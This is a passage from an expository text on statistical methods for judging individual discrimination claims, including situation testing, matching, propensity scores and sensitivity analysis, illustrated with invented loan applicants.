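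One advantage of comparing Ana with a man in the bank's files is that his salary and the bank's decision about him are real, whereas the figure of 43 for Ana's salary as a man comes only from a model. His file may still be a poor guide to what would have happened to Ana, but a court can inspect it, and the bank can argue about specific differences between them.

Records also allow many comparisons at once, which matters because a single man who got a loan might have been lucky. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, say that courts require evidence that rules out chance, and that comparing several people on each side helps provide it. They add that causal fairness methods have yet to be used outside academia.

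Finally, matching does not require an equation for how sex affects salary. The analyst must still choose the covariates, decide how to measure similarity, and assume that the matched men do not differ from Ana in any unrecorded way that influenced the bank. Those are serious requirements, but much weaker than having to specify a complete causal model.

### The nearest-neighbour method

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned situation testing into a search through records in 2011. (Some later papers cite the first author as Thanh.) Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, set out the calculation. For a woman whom a bank has refused, it has four steps:

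1. Choose the covariates and a distance that combines them.
2. Find the k women and the k men nearest to her, leaving her out.
3. Subtract the refusal rate of those men from the refusal rate of those women.
4. Treat her as a victim of discrimination if the difference is at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the analyst has chosen.

As a formula, the score is

Δ = (refusals among the k nearest women)/k − (refusals among the k nearest men)/k.

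The distance has to combine numerical and categorical covariates. Pappadà and Pauli describe the one that Luong and colleagues used as a Gower-type distance. A Gower distance is usually the average of the contributions from each covariate. A numerical covariate contributes the difference between two people's values divided by the covariate's range, which is between 0 and 1. A categorical covariate contributes 0 if the two people are in the same category and 1 if they are not.

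The comparison includes other women as well as men because the women's refusal rate shows whether the bank's treatment of this woman fits a pattern. If the bank refuses most people with her covariates, the rates for women and men will both be high and the score will be near zero.

The neighbours also have to be chosen separately from each group. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) contrasts situation testing with a measure called consistency, which compares each person's decision with those of the nearest neighbours from any group. Suppose a city's black and white residents differ so much on the recorded traits that everyone's nearest neighbours are of their own race. A lender that rejected every black resident and accepted every white one would get a perfect consistency score.

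### Ana's neighbours at a second bank

Suppose Ana applies to another bank, where loan officers weigh salary, years in the current job and housing. She earns 38, has been in her job for 6 years and rents her home. The bank refuses her. Salaries among its applicants span a range of 40 and years in the job a range of 20. These invented people are her nearest neighbours:

| Applicant | Salary | Years in job | Housing | Distance from Ana | Decision |
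|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 40 | 6 | rents | 0.017 | refused |
| Carol | 38 | 4 | rents | 0.033 | refused |
| Dina | 36 | 8 | rents | 0.050 | approved |
| Eva | 42 | 10 | rents | 0.100 | refused |
| Femi | 36 | 6 | rents | 0.017 | approved |
| Greg | 38 | 8 | rents | 0.033 | approved |
| Hugo | 42 | 8 | rents | 0.067 | refused |
| Ivan | 38 | 6 | owns | 0.333 | approved |

Hugo's distance, for example, is (4/40 + 2/20 + 0)/3 = 0.067. With k = 4, the bank refused three of the four women and one of the four men, so Δ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, Ana has a case.

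With k = 3 she does not, because Eva and Ivan drop out, the refusal rates become two thirds and one third, and Δ falls to 0.33. With k = 1, only Beth and Femi remain and Δ is 1. The verdict thus depends on k, which has nothing to do with the bank's conduct.

A small k keeps the neighbours similar to Ana, but a difference in refusal rates could then easily arise by chance. If the officers had refused four of these eight people at random, they would have had a 24% chance of refusing at least three of the women. With 32 people on each side and the same refusal rates, the corresponding chance would be below one in a thousand. But a larger k brings in people who resemble Ana less. Ivan is already a doubtful comparator, since he owns his home and the officers may have approved him for that reason.

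The distance also treats the difference between owning and renting as equal to the whole range of salaries, because housing is a category. Nobody made that judgement about Ivan deliberately. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their measure of similarity, and *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) lists the need for a distance function as a drawback of individual definitions of fairness. It describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weight for each covariate from the data, so an analyst need not count them all equally.

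### Choosing covariates with a causal graph

Some covariates should not enter the distance. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) proposes choosing which to include with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The distance then uses only the direct causes of the decision, excluding the protected attribute. This method requires a causal graph, but not the equations that a structural causal model also needs.

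Zhang and Wu illustrate the idea with university applicants. A woman with a B in the entrance test applies for computer science, and the university rejects her. She is short and light. The records include two men of interest:

- One applied for computer science with a B, is tall and heavy, and got in.
- The other applied for electrical engineering with a B, is short and light, and did not.

If the distance counts mismatches over subject, score, height and weight, the engineer is nearer to her than the computer scientist is, with one mismatch instead of two. The engineer was also rejected, so the comparison doesn't suggest discrimination. But height and weight have no effect on admission. Without them, the computer scientist matches her exactly, and the university admitted him. The other women in the example who applied for computer science were all rejected, so with k = 1 her discrimination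 score goes from 0 to 1.

Leaving out a relevant covariate can cause the opposite mistake. In another of Zhang and Wu's examples, 25% of women and 35% of men with low test scores are admitted, as are 55% of women and 65% of men with high scores. An analyst who matched on test score alone would find a gap of ten percentage points at both levels. As at Berkeley, the gap arises because women apply more often for the subject that admits fewer people, here computer science. It disappears if the analyst also matches on subject.

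In principle, matching on irrelevant covariates does no harm. Zhang and Wu report that the difference in admission rates between women and men who share every covariate equals the difference between those who share only the direct causes. This result assumes their causal model and exact matches for everyone. The causal graph matters in practice because limited records may not contain exact matches. Height and weight mislead in the small example because no man matches the woman on all four covariates, so a man of similar build can count as a close match even if his subject differs.

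Zhang, Wu and Wu also use the graph to weight the covariates. Their distance between persons i and j is

d(i, j) = Σ |effect of changing covariate q from i's value to j's value| × |difference between the two values|,

where the sum runs over the direct causes q, and the effect is the change in the probability of a favourable decision when the other direct causes stay fixed. Among the computer science applicants in the example, half of those with an A got in, half of those with a B, and nobody with a C. So an A and a B are close together as far as admission is concerned, while a B and a C are far apart, although each pair is one grade apart. Makhlouf and colleagues find this distance unnecessarily complex, since the effects have to be recalculated for every pair of people, and point out that ordinary matching uses much simpler ones. Their complaint is about the weights, however, and an analyst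 could keep the selection of covariates and drop the weighting.

Ana's first bank looks only at salary, so salary is the only direct cause of its decision, and the rule compares her with men who earn 38. The bank refused all of them, as it refused all the women who earn 38, so her score is 0. The calculation for counterfactual fairness reached the opposite conclusion because it compared her with a man who earns 43. More data would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a trait that sex has influenced should stay fixed. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that their method detects only direct discrimination.

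### Exact matches and how they disappear

Exact matching, the strictest way to avoid doubtful comparators like Ivan, accepts only people whose covariates are all identical to the complainant's. It doesn't require a distance measure or a choice of k, but matches quickly become rare as covariates are added. Suppose the records include 1,000 men, and the covariates are independent, each with five equally common values. On average, 200 men match a woman on one covariate, 40 on two, 8 on three and fewer than 2 on four. With five covariates, the chance that even one man matches her is about 27%. Real covariates are related to one another, so the numbers usually fall more slowly. German Credit, a dataset that fairness researchers often use, has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be more than a million possible profiles.

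Coarsened exact matching relaxes the requirement by first grouping numbers into bands. Salaries of 36 and 39 might both fall into the band from 35 to 40, and two people match if they share every band and every category. Pappadà and Pauli use such matches to give each member of the protected group a score,

D = y − ȳ,

where y is the person's own outcome, 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and ȳ is the share of favourable outcomes among the matched people outside the group. If the bank refused a woman and approved three of the four men in her cell, D is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Negative values indicate discrimination against her and positive values indicate favourable treatment.

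This score is in one way more individual than the nearest-neighbour score, because it uses the complainant's own outcome, whereas Δ would be the same if the bank had approved her. But D makes it harder to tell discrimination from bad luck. If the bank approves 60% of the women and 60% of the men in a cell, for reasons that do not appear in the records, every woman it refused gets −0.6 and every woman it approved gets +0.4. The average is zero, as it should be, yet each refused woman seems to have a strong complaint. The nearest-neighbour score would be about zero for all of them, since it subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. For a single complainant, a large negative D on its own is weak evidence of discrimination.

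Coarsening does not guarantee a match either. Analysts estimating an average effect can discard unmatched people, but that leaves a complainant with an unusual profile without an answer. Pappadà and Pauli therefore add covariates one at a time. They compare the woman first with all men, then with men who match her on one covariate, then on two, and so on. When no man matches her any longer, she keeps the last score calculated. Because the result depends on the order of the covariates, they repeat the procedure with many random orders and average the scores. This gives everyone a score, but the score of a woman with a rare combination of traits may depend on little more than the approval rate of men in general, which is the kind of group comparison that matching was supposed to improve on.

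They tested the score on census income records and on two sets of records from New York's criminal justice system, with non-white people as the protected group. The income data cover 45,222 people, and the favourable outcome is earning more than $50,000, which is not a decision anyone made. They created versions of the data without discrimination, for instance by shuffling the race labels. They also created versions with extra discrimination by making some non-white people's outcomes unfavourable and some white people's favourable. On the income data, D fell when they altered 5% of outcomes this way and fell further at 10%. The nearest-neighbour score with k = 32 changed less.

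Pappadà and Pauli suggest that the difference arises because the nearest-neighbour score always averages over 32 people, while D can be based on a very small cell. That seems plausible, but scores from small cells also vary more by chance. The comparison shows that D responds more to discrimination across a whole dataset, but it provides less evidence about whether the people with the lowest scores are those whose outcomes were altered.

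### What distant neighbours do to the result

Poor matches can push the result in one direction as well as add noise, as Ana's first bank shows. The bank approves everyone who earns at least 40 and treats women and men with equal salaries alike. Suppose that U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and that men earn 40 on average and women 35. An analyst who compares Ana with people earning between 37 and 39 finds that the bank refused all of them, so the difference between women and men is zero.

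Suppose the analyst now accepts anyone within 4 of her salary, from 34 to 42. The bank refused about 88% of the women in that range and 69% of the men. The 19-point gap arises because the men in the range tend to earn more than the women. An analyst who believed that these people were equally well paid would wrongly conclude that the bank treats men and women with the same salary differently. Increasing k has the same effect as widening the range, and collecting more neighbours at the same distances would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

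d'Alessandro and colleagues present grouping similar people as the usual remedy when few share an exact profile. It is a reasonable remedy as long as the groups stay narrow. An analyst can check this by comparing the covariates of the matched women and men, and can set a maximum distance beyond which nobody counts as a match. At the second bank, a limit of 0.1 would exclude Ivan. The price is that some complainants will have no comparators left. Another response is to match on the propensity score, which condenses all the covariates into one number.

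### Matched people in place of counterfactuals

Some researchers use matched people as stand-ins for the counterfactual. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) examines whether credit models rely on the same features when they assess women and men, or white and non-white applicants. Popoola and Sheppard rejected the approach of changing only an applicant's race because, given residential segregation, the new race and the unchanged postal code may be a combination that hardly exists in the population.

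Popoola and Sheppard pair each applicant with the nearest real person from the other group. They measure distance using only financial features, such as income and existing debts, which they put on a common scale. They leave out postal codes and other likely proxies for the protected attribute. The two people must also have the same label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, so that a difference in creditworthiness does not explain a difference in the model's reasoning. A maximum distance can exclude poor matches. They write of these pairs, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity."

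They then split the model's output for each person into contributions from the individual features, and measure how far the two sets of contributions diverge, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. On German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, an ordinary model had an average divergence of 0.559. For 67.9% of applicants, it gave both members of the pair the same prediction for what the study counts as different reasons. Training the model to reduce the divergence lowered the average to 0.208 and the share of such applicants to 17.1%. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell slightly, from 0.826 to 0.815.

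It is hard to say how much of the original divergence was unfair. Popoola and Sheppard list seven features for matching on German Credit, including the loan's amount and duration and the applicant's age, but the dataset has 20, so the paired people could differ on the others. They acknowledge that differences between the paired people leave some divergence even in a model that treats the groups identically, and that a different choice of financial features may lead to different matches and scores. The results show that their training makes a model's explanations more alike across such pairs, but not that the model's explanation for a particular woman would have been different had she been a man.

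Requiring equal labels also works better for checking a model than for judging a complaint like Ana's. If the label is the bank's past decision, her comparators will all be men whom the bank refused, so the comparison cannot show that it approved others just like her. If the label is repayment, Ana has no label, because the bank never lent her the money.

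## Matching and weighting by propensity score

When exact matches are scarce, an analyst can match people on the propensity score instead. It replaces all the covariates with a single number, the probability that a person belongs to the protected group given those covariates:

e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x).

If women make up 40% of the applicants with a certain salary, length of service and type of housing, everyone with that profile has a propensity score of 0.4, including the men. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proposed the score in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* for studies that compare treated and untreated people without random assignment.

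### Why one number can balance many covariates

Rosenbaum and Rubin's central result is that, among people with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. The proof is short. Take the people with covariates x, whose score is e. By definition, a share e of them belong to the protected group, and learning the score adds nothing, because x already determines it:

P(A = 1 | X = x, e(X) = e) = e.

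Now take everybody with score e, whatever their covariates. The share of them in the protected group is the average of their scores, which are all e:

P(A = 1 | e(X) = e) = E[e(X) | e(X) = e] = e.

The two probabilities are equal, so once we know a person's score, their covariates give no further information about which group they belong to. Women and men with the same score therefore have the same mix of covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that no coarser summary balances the covariates, because the score can be computed from any summary that does.

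The analyst has to estimate the score, usually with a logistic regression that predicts group membership from the covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin did this for 1,515 heart patients who were treated with either bypass surgery or drugs. The records had 74 covariates, far too many for exact matching. Rosenbaum and Rubin sorted the patients by score into five equal groups and compared surgical and drug patients within each. The F statistic, which measures how clearly the surgical and drug patients differ on a covariate, had a median of 10.9 across the covariates before the sorting and 0.2 after it.

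### Two applicants with a score of 0.4

Balance is a property of groups, and two people with the same score can be unlike each other. Suppose a lender's applicants with a score of 0.4 are 50 low earners who have held their jobs for years (20 women and 30 men) and 100 high earners who have just changed jobs (40 women and 60 men). A third of the women and a third of the men are low earners, as the theorem requires.

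The lender approves all the high earners and refuses all the low earners, regardless of sex. It approves two thirds of each sex, so the average difference is zero, which is correct. Now suppose an analyst pairs each woman with a randomly chosen man who has the same score. Each of the 20 refused women has a two-in-three chance of being paired with a high earner, so about 13 of them will seem to have been discriminated against. About 13 of the 40 approved women will be paired with a low earner and seem to have been favoured. These errors cancel in the average, but they still matter to a court deciding one woman's case.

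Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, describes such mismatches as chance differences that average to zero over many pairs, but also accepts that the data cannot identify the effect on an individual. The score was designed for estimating average effects, and a single pair matched on the score alone is worse evidence about a complainant than a pair matched closely on salary and length of service.

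### When the treatment is being a woman

In this framework, as Makhlouf and colleagues explain, the protected attribute takes the place of the treatment. The analogy is awkward because Rosenbaum and Rubin require covariates measured before the treatment, as when doctors examined the heart patients before surgery. A woman's salary and occupation are determined long after her sex. A score of 0.4 means only that about 40% of applicants with that combination of traits are women, not that an applicant had a 40% chance of becoming a woman.

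The balancing result still holds, because it is mathematically true of any two groups. A causal conclusion also needs unconfoundedness and overlap. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if these conditions hold given the covariates, they also hold given the score, so the average difference between the groups at each score equals the average effect at that score. But the proof does not show that the conditions hold given the covariates. If the lender also relied on an unrecorded trait that differs between women and men, matching on the score would not remove the resulting distortion.

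The analyst must also still decide which traits to hold fixed when using the score. At Ana's first bank, salary is the only covariate. With equal numbers of women and men and the salaries assumed earlier, her salary of 38 gives a score of about 0.46, and no other salary gives the same score. Matching on the score therefore leads to the same conclusion as matching on salary, that the bank did not discriminate. It is still an all-else-equal comparison, which changes sex while holding salary fixed.

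Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, note that potential-outcome methods do not assume that a causal graph is available. This is useful when analysts disagree about the graph. But an analyst would need the graph to determine whether salary is a confounder or a mediator, and a logistic regression can be fitted with salary as a covariate in either case.

### Building and checking the matched groups

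The simplest procedure pairs each woman with the man whose score is nearest. Analysts usually compare scores on the scale log(e/(1 − e)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. They may match with replacement, so that one man can be paired with several women, or without it, so that each man is paired at most once. Replacement gives closer matches but makes the result depend on fewer men.

A caliper is a limit on how far apart the scores in a pair may be. Wan recommends 0.2 standard deviations of the transformed score, and cites earlier work in which that width removed over 90% of the bias from confounding. If that standard deviation is 1, a woman with a score of 0.4 can match only men with scores between about 0.35 and 0.45. Women with no man within the caliper drop out, so the average no longer covers them.

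To bring the paired individuals closer together, an analyst can use the caliper to make a shortlist of men and then choose among them by Mahalanobis distance:

d(i, j) = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the covariates. The formula measures each covariate relative to its spread and avoids counting strongly correlated covariates twice. Rosenbaum and Rubin warn that it can try too hard to match a rare yes-or-no trait exactly, at the expense of the other covariates. For the individual question this combination seems better than the score alone, since it at least looks at the traits themselves.

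Full matching keeps more people by dividing them into sets of one woman with one or more men, or one man with one or more women, with scores as close as possible within each set. To estimate the average effect on women, the analyst weights the men so that their total weight in each set equals the number of women. A man who shares a set with three women gets a weight of three, and four men who share a set with one woman get a weight of a quarter each.

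After matching, the analyst has to check whether the covariates really balance. A common measure is the standardised mean difference, which for each covariate is

(mean for women − mean for men) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. Wan gives the usual rule of thumb that the result should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If matched women earn 37 on average and matched men 38, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, the difference is −0.2 and the analyst should try again. A test of statistical significance is a poor substitute, because a difference can become insignificant merely because matching has shrunk the sample.

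Matching and weighting should be done before anyone looks at the decisions. *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 2023) defines the design of a study as the work done before anyone examines outcomes. In a discrimination case, this order stops either side from trying different matches until one gives the answer that side wants.

### Can stricter matching make things worse?

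*Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) argues that matching on propensity scores often increases the imbalance it is supposed to reduce. Matching on the score imitates a completely randomised experiment, in which a coin toss decides each participant's treatment, so the groups are alike on average but can differ in any particular experiment. Matching on the covariates themselves imitates a fully blocked experiment, which is better because the researcher first pairs people with identical covariates and then tosses a coin within each pair, so the recorded covariates balance exactly.

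They also describe a paradox in which tightening the caliper makes the groups more alike at first, then less alike. Once the groups are about as alike as random assignment would make them, discarding the pairs with the largest gaps in score amounts to discarding people at random. To adapt one of their examples, suppose there are two women and two men, and one of each sex is a graduate. The groups balance perfectly, but if we drop one woman and one man at random, half the time we are left with a graduate and a non-graduate.

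Analysts usually run a regression on the matched data to correct remaining differences, and the worse the balance, the more the answer depends on which regression they choose. King and Nielsen fitted 512 regressions to each of 100 simulated datasets. As they discarded more pairs under score matching, the spread of the 512 estimates first fell and then rose sharply, while under Mahalanobis matching it kept falling. They found similar patterns in two published political studies and in most of the more than 20 unpublished datasets they checked. Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues examined the problem in drug research in *Implications of the propensity score matching paradox in pharmacoepidemiology* (2018), and according to Wan they too found that imbalance eventually rose. This dependence on the choice of regression matters in litigation because each side can hire an expert who prefers a different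 one.

In *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, Jann (2017) responds to an earlier draft and blames the harm on one-to-one matching without replacement, which throws away good matches. An analyst who keeps every man within the caliper, or gives closer men more weight, need not discard anyone at random. Jann concedes that regressions after matching can do more harm with scores than with Mahalanobis distance, and that results for a subgroup are invalid unless the analyst matches again within it. The choice of distance measure can matter even with better algorithms. In his example of union membership and wages, the raw wage gap was 1.43, and the estimated effect on union members was 0.61 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.39 with the propensity score.

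Wan objects to how King and Nielsen measured imbalance and bias. Their measure of imbalance adds up distances, which are never negative, so mismatches in opposite directions cannot cancel. To show bias, they took the largest estimate from the 512 regressions, and that estimate would be biased even in a perfect experiment. Wan simulated 5,000 samples of 1,500 people with five confounders. Once the caliper reached 0.2 standard deviations, the standardised mean difference for the confounder he tracked averaged about zero. It stayed there as he tightened the caliper further, although the Mahalanobis distance rose. Even regressions that left out confounders were then nearly unbiased. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsen Exact Matching* (2026) adds that coarsened exact matching, one of the alternatives King and Nielsen recommend, is also inexact, because people in the same band can still differ.

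Wan seems right that the paradox does not bias the average over repeated samples. But King and Nielsen reasonably answer that a researcher has only one dataset, and chance imbalance in it can still make the estimate wrong. A single complainant is in a worse position than either side considers, because Wan's defence relies on mismatches cancelling over many pairs and the complainant has only one pair.

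### High pay and police arrests

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, used both weighting and matching to study discrimination. They proposed two tests. The first requires the average effect over the whole population to be zero, and the second requires the average effect on the protected group to be zero.

For the whole population they used weighting. Each person counts in proportion to

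P(A = a) / P(A = a | X = x),

where a is the group the person actually belongs to. In a population that is half female, a woman with a score of 0.2 counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and a man with the same score counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weights give more influence to people whose traits are unusual for their group, so that each group comes to resemble the population. For the protected group they used matching. In both cases they then ran a regression of the outcome on the protected attribute and the covariates. They describe the matching estimate as doubly robust, meaning that it should be reliable in large samples if either the matching model or the regression is right.

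They first tried the methods on 1,000 artificial people whose outcome did not depend on the protected attribute. All the estimates were zero to within rounding error. This is a weak test, though. The outcome was an exact linear function of the covariates, with no noise, and the regression had the same form, so the regression would have given the right answer even with bad matches.

The real data were the Adult census income records, with 46,033 people and 45 covariates, and New York police stops of white and Black Hispanic men in 2014, with 7,593 records and 73 covariates. Exact matching found no matches at all. The other methods gave these results, where an odds ratio of 1 means no difference:

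| Method | Odds of high pay, women relative to men | Odds of arrest, Black Hispanic relative to white men | p-value for arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on the score | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour with caliper | 0.52 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Mahalanobis within caliper | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Full matching | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Weighting over the whole population | 0.34 | 1.31 | 0.03 |

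High pay means more than $50,000 a year. All the results for pay are statistically significant. For example, if 30% of a group of men have high pay, an odds ratio of 0.56 implies that about 19% of comparable women do. Khademi and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of discrimination against women on average.

The matches behind that conclusion deserve some caution. Before matching, the average scores of women and men on the transformed scale differed by 3.35 standard deviations, so the recorded traits came close to separating the sexes. Nearest-neighbour matching paired 13,330 women with only 4,922 different men. Full matching reduced the difference in scores to 0.0009, but this shows only that the algorithm matched people closely on the score, as it was designed to do. Khademi and colleagues present plots of each covariate's balance only for the artificial data, so we cannot tell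 how well occupation or working hours balanced.

Khademi and colleagues interpret the matching results on arrests as a lack of evidence for racial bias, in contrast to their weighting result and the earlier analysis by Kusner and colleagues. They suggest that the analyses differ because they average over different people, and because fairness on average does not imply fairness to individuals. The analyses do target different effects, but their results may not conflict. All four matching estimates point in the same direction as the weighting estimate, and one is larger. With full matching, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.84 to 1.63, which includes 1.31, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a substantial one.

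In a footnote, Khademi and colleagues observe that other covariates are unlikely to cause a person's race or gender, so adjusting for them as confounders may be unnecessary. They infer that their estimates probably reflect direct effects rather than total ones. The 0.56 does not include any effect of sex that works through occupation.

### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Matching can balance only recorded covariates. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much an unrecorded trait would have to matter before it could explain a result away. Its parameter, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which two matched people may differ in their odds of belonging to the protected group because of the unrecorded trait. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden bias. In a pair of one woman and one man, the chance that a particular one of them is the woman then lies between

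1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ),

which is between one third and two thirds if Γ is 2.

Suppose a bank approved one person and refused the other in each of 100 matched pairs of a man and a woman, and approved the man in 70 of them. If sex made no difference, the probability of at least 70 such pairs would be about 0.00004 at Γ = 1. At Γ = 1.5, a hidden trait that helped applicants and was more common among men could make the man the approved one 60% of the time, which would raise the probability of at least 70 such pairs to about 0.025. At Γ = 2, that probability would exceed 0.25. The result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.6, so a lawyer for the bank would have to suggest a hidden trait at least that strong.

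Khademi and colleagues tried values of Γ from 1 to 10. On the income data, they report that the full-matching result holds up to 4.5 and the other results hold throughout. These values are surprisingly high. In the example, a hidden trait with a Γ of 70/30, or about 2.3, could produce the 70–30 split by itself, so the result could not hold above that value however many pairs were added. An odds ratio of 0.56 corresponds to a split of about 1.8 to 1, so the reported values would make sense only if the raw outcomes in the matched pairs differed far more than the adjusted estimates do.

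For arrests, they report robustness up to Γ = 3 for full matching, up to 8.5 for nearest-neighbour matching with a caliper, and throughout for the other two methods. These results are hard to interpret for a null finding, because they look for the value of Γ where the upper bound on the p-value crosses 0.05. That bound can only rise with Γ, so if the p-value starts at 0.36, the bound can never cross 0.05. The software may have reported a crossing because it tested the matched outcomes directly rather than the regression estimates, but then the values do not describe the null findings in the table.

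For a null finding, it would be more useful to calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be to conceal discrimination of a given size. For example, police might stop Black Hispanic men on weaker suspicion, so that fewer of those stopped had done anything that called for arrest. Here we hardly need the calculation, because even without a hidden trait the confidence interval includes odds of arrest 1.6 times as high. The null finding is therefore too imprecise to be robust evidence that race made no difference.

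### Weighting one person's neighbours

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, brought the score back to the individual. They start as in nearest-neighbour situation testing, except that they take the 15 people nearest to the complainant from both groups together. They then adjust for remaining differences between the women and men in that neighbourhood. Each man receives the weight

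w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which implies that a profile's frequency among women divided by its frequency among men is proportional to e(x)/(1 − e(x)). A profile with a score of 0.8 has four women for every man, so each man with that profile gets a weight of 4. If the estimated scores are right, the weighted men have the same mix of covariates as the women.

Their score for the complainant is the share of the women who received the unfavourable decision minus the weighted share of the men who did. In their example, a woman has a low income, and her 15 neighbours are 7 women, 4 with low incomes, and 8 men, 3 with low incomes. If all the men have a score of 0.5, each counts once and the difference is

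4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196.

Suppose instead that the five men with high incomes have a score of 0.8. Each of them now counts four times, so the men's total weight is 3 + 5 × 4 = 23, and the difference becomes

4/7 − 3/23 = 0.441.

The case looks stronger because the men who did well have recorded traits that most resemble those of women. If those five men had a score of 0, there would be a failure of overlap, because no women would have their traits and the records would contain nobody to compare them with. The men would get zero weight, and the difference would be 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429, which suggests favouritism but really reflects the lack of overlap.

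The same 15 people with the same outcomes can give a strong case, a weak one or none, depending on a logistic regression fitted to the whole dataset. This example exaggerates the swing, because near neighbours should have similar traits and hence similar scores. But large weights are still a danger, because a man with a score of 0.95 counts 19 times and one with a score of 0.99 counts 99 times. The result for a woman with a typically female profile may therefore depend on one or two unusual men.

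Weighting can also reduce the influence of doubtful comparators. Ivan, the homeowner among Ana's four male neighbours at the second bank, would count a quarter as much as the others if his propensity score were 0.2 and theirs 0.5. The men's refusal rate would rise from 0.25 to about 0.31, and Ana's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. But this works only if home ownership is more common among men. If women and men owned homes equally often, Ivan would keep his full weight, even if the bank had approved him because of his house. The weights correct for traits that differ between the groups, so a trait that affects the bank's decision but is equally common in both can still distort an individual comparison.

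Qureshi and colleagues estimated the propensity score on the Adult data from marital status, age, occupation and weekly hours. Weighting usually lowered the measured discrimination against women, so they conclude that the unweighted difference often overstates discrimination. In a second dataset, on crime in 1,994 American communities, weighting raised the measured discrimination against majority-black communities.

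They also looked for the kinds of women with the highest and lowest scores. The average difference was 20.2 percentage points against women who were unmarried, divorced, separated, widowed or living without their husbands, and 27.4 points against those in this group with clerical jobs. Married women had an average difference of 1.2 points in their favour, which rose to 21.1 points for those who worked under 34.5 hours a week in clerical, managerial, professional or technical jobs. Qureshi and colleagues say that such findings can serve as evidence in court, but that claim is too strong for these data, because nobody made a decision about the people in them. For example, a high household income might let some married people work short hours without any employer favouring them.

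### Is resembling women a confounder?

Qureshi and colleagues call men with high propensity scores "femalish" in their characteristics. In the Adult data, the chance of high pay falls steeply as the score rises, for men as well as women. They treat this as confounding, which the weights should remove, and give working hours as an example. Women often work fewer hours, and people who work fewer hours earn less, so hours can predict both sex and salary.

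But a confounder has to be a common cause of sex and pay, and working hours do not affect a person's sex. If sex influences hours, for instance through expectations about who looks after children, hours are a mediator. There can still be good reason to adjust for hours. An employer who pays everyone the same hourly wage does not treat a woman worse by paying her for the 20 hours she works, and the right comparator for showing this is a man who also works 20 hours. But this is a judgement about which differences justify unequal pay, and the correlation between hours and sex does not support it.

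Suppose an employer pays less for any job because mostly women do it. The few men in those jobs earn as little as the women, and the score is high for both. An analyst who weights by the score would compare the women with those men and find no discrimination. The weighting hides the discrimination because it adjusts for holding a job typical of women, which is the reason for the low pay.

Qureshi and colleagues dropped relationship status from the score because it was a proxy for sex, and their general rule removes variables whose correlation with group membership exceeds 95%. The rule makes sense statistically, since such variables destroy the overlap between the groups, but it is an arbitrary test of what may excuse a difference in pay. Whether a trait is treated as a proxy for sex or as a possible innocent explanation could depend on whether its correlation is 96% or 94%.

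In one experiment, Qureshi and colleagues changed 80% of the high incomes among clerical workers, both women and men, to low ones. The unweighted measure of discrimination barely changed, while the weighted one fell, especially for people with high propensity scores. They take this as a success because the new disadvantage came from occupation, not sex. That reading is fair for a claim of direct discrimination. But clerical work was one of the traits that predicted being a woman in these data, so a penalty on clerical workers would fall disproportionately on women. A woman who complained of indirect discrimination would want to challenge that penalty, but an analyst who included occupation in the propensity score would already have treated it as justified.

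## Combining a modelled counterfactual with matched groups

At Ana's first bank, modelling and matching gave opposite answers because modelling compared her with a man who earns 43 and matching compared her with men who earn 38. Alvarez and Ruggieri combine the two methods in a procedure called counterfactual situation testing, which they published in 2023 and extended in 2025. The procedure uses a causal model to determine what kind of man to compare her with, then uses the bank's records to find out what happened to real men of that kind.

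The procedure changes only how ordinary situation testing selects people from the other group. The k people from the complainant's own group are still those nearest to her actual covariates, but the k people from the other group are those nearest to the covariates she would have had in that group, according to the model. Her score Δ is again p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the refusal rate among the people from her own group and p₀ is the rate among those from the other group. At Ana's first bank, the women who earn about 38 were all refused and the men who earn about 43 were all approved, so her score is 1 instead of 0. Alvarez and Ruggieri defend the change by arguing that if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach a given salary, men with that salary are not her equals.

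They also give each score a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, its lower limit is

Δ − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/k),

and a case is statistically significant if this limit is above zero. Refusal rates of 0.75 and 0.25 give a lower limit just below zero with k = 4, and of 0.24 with k = 15.

### Loans and law school places

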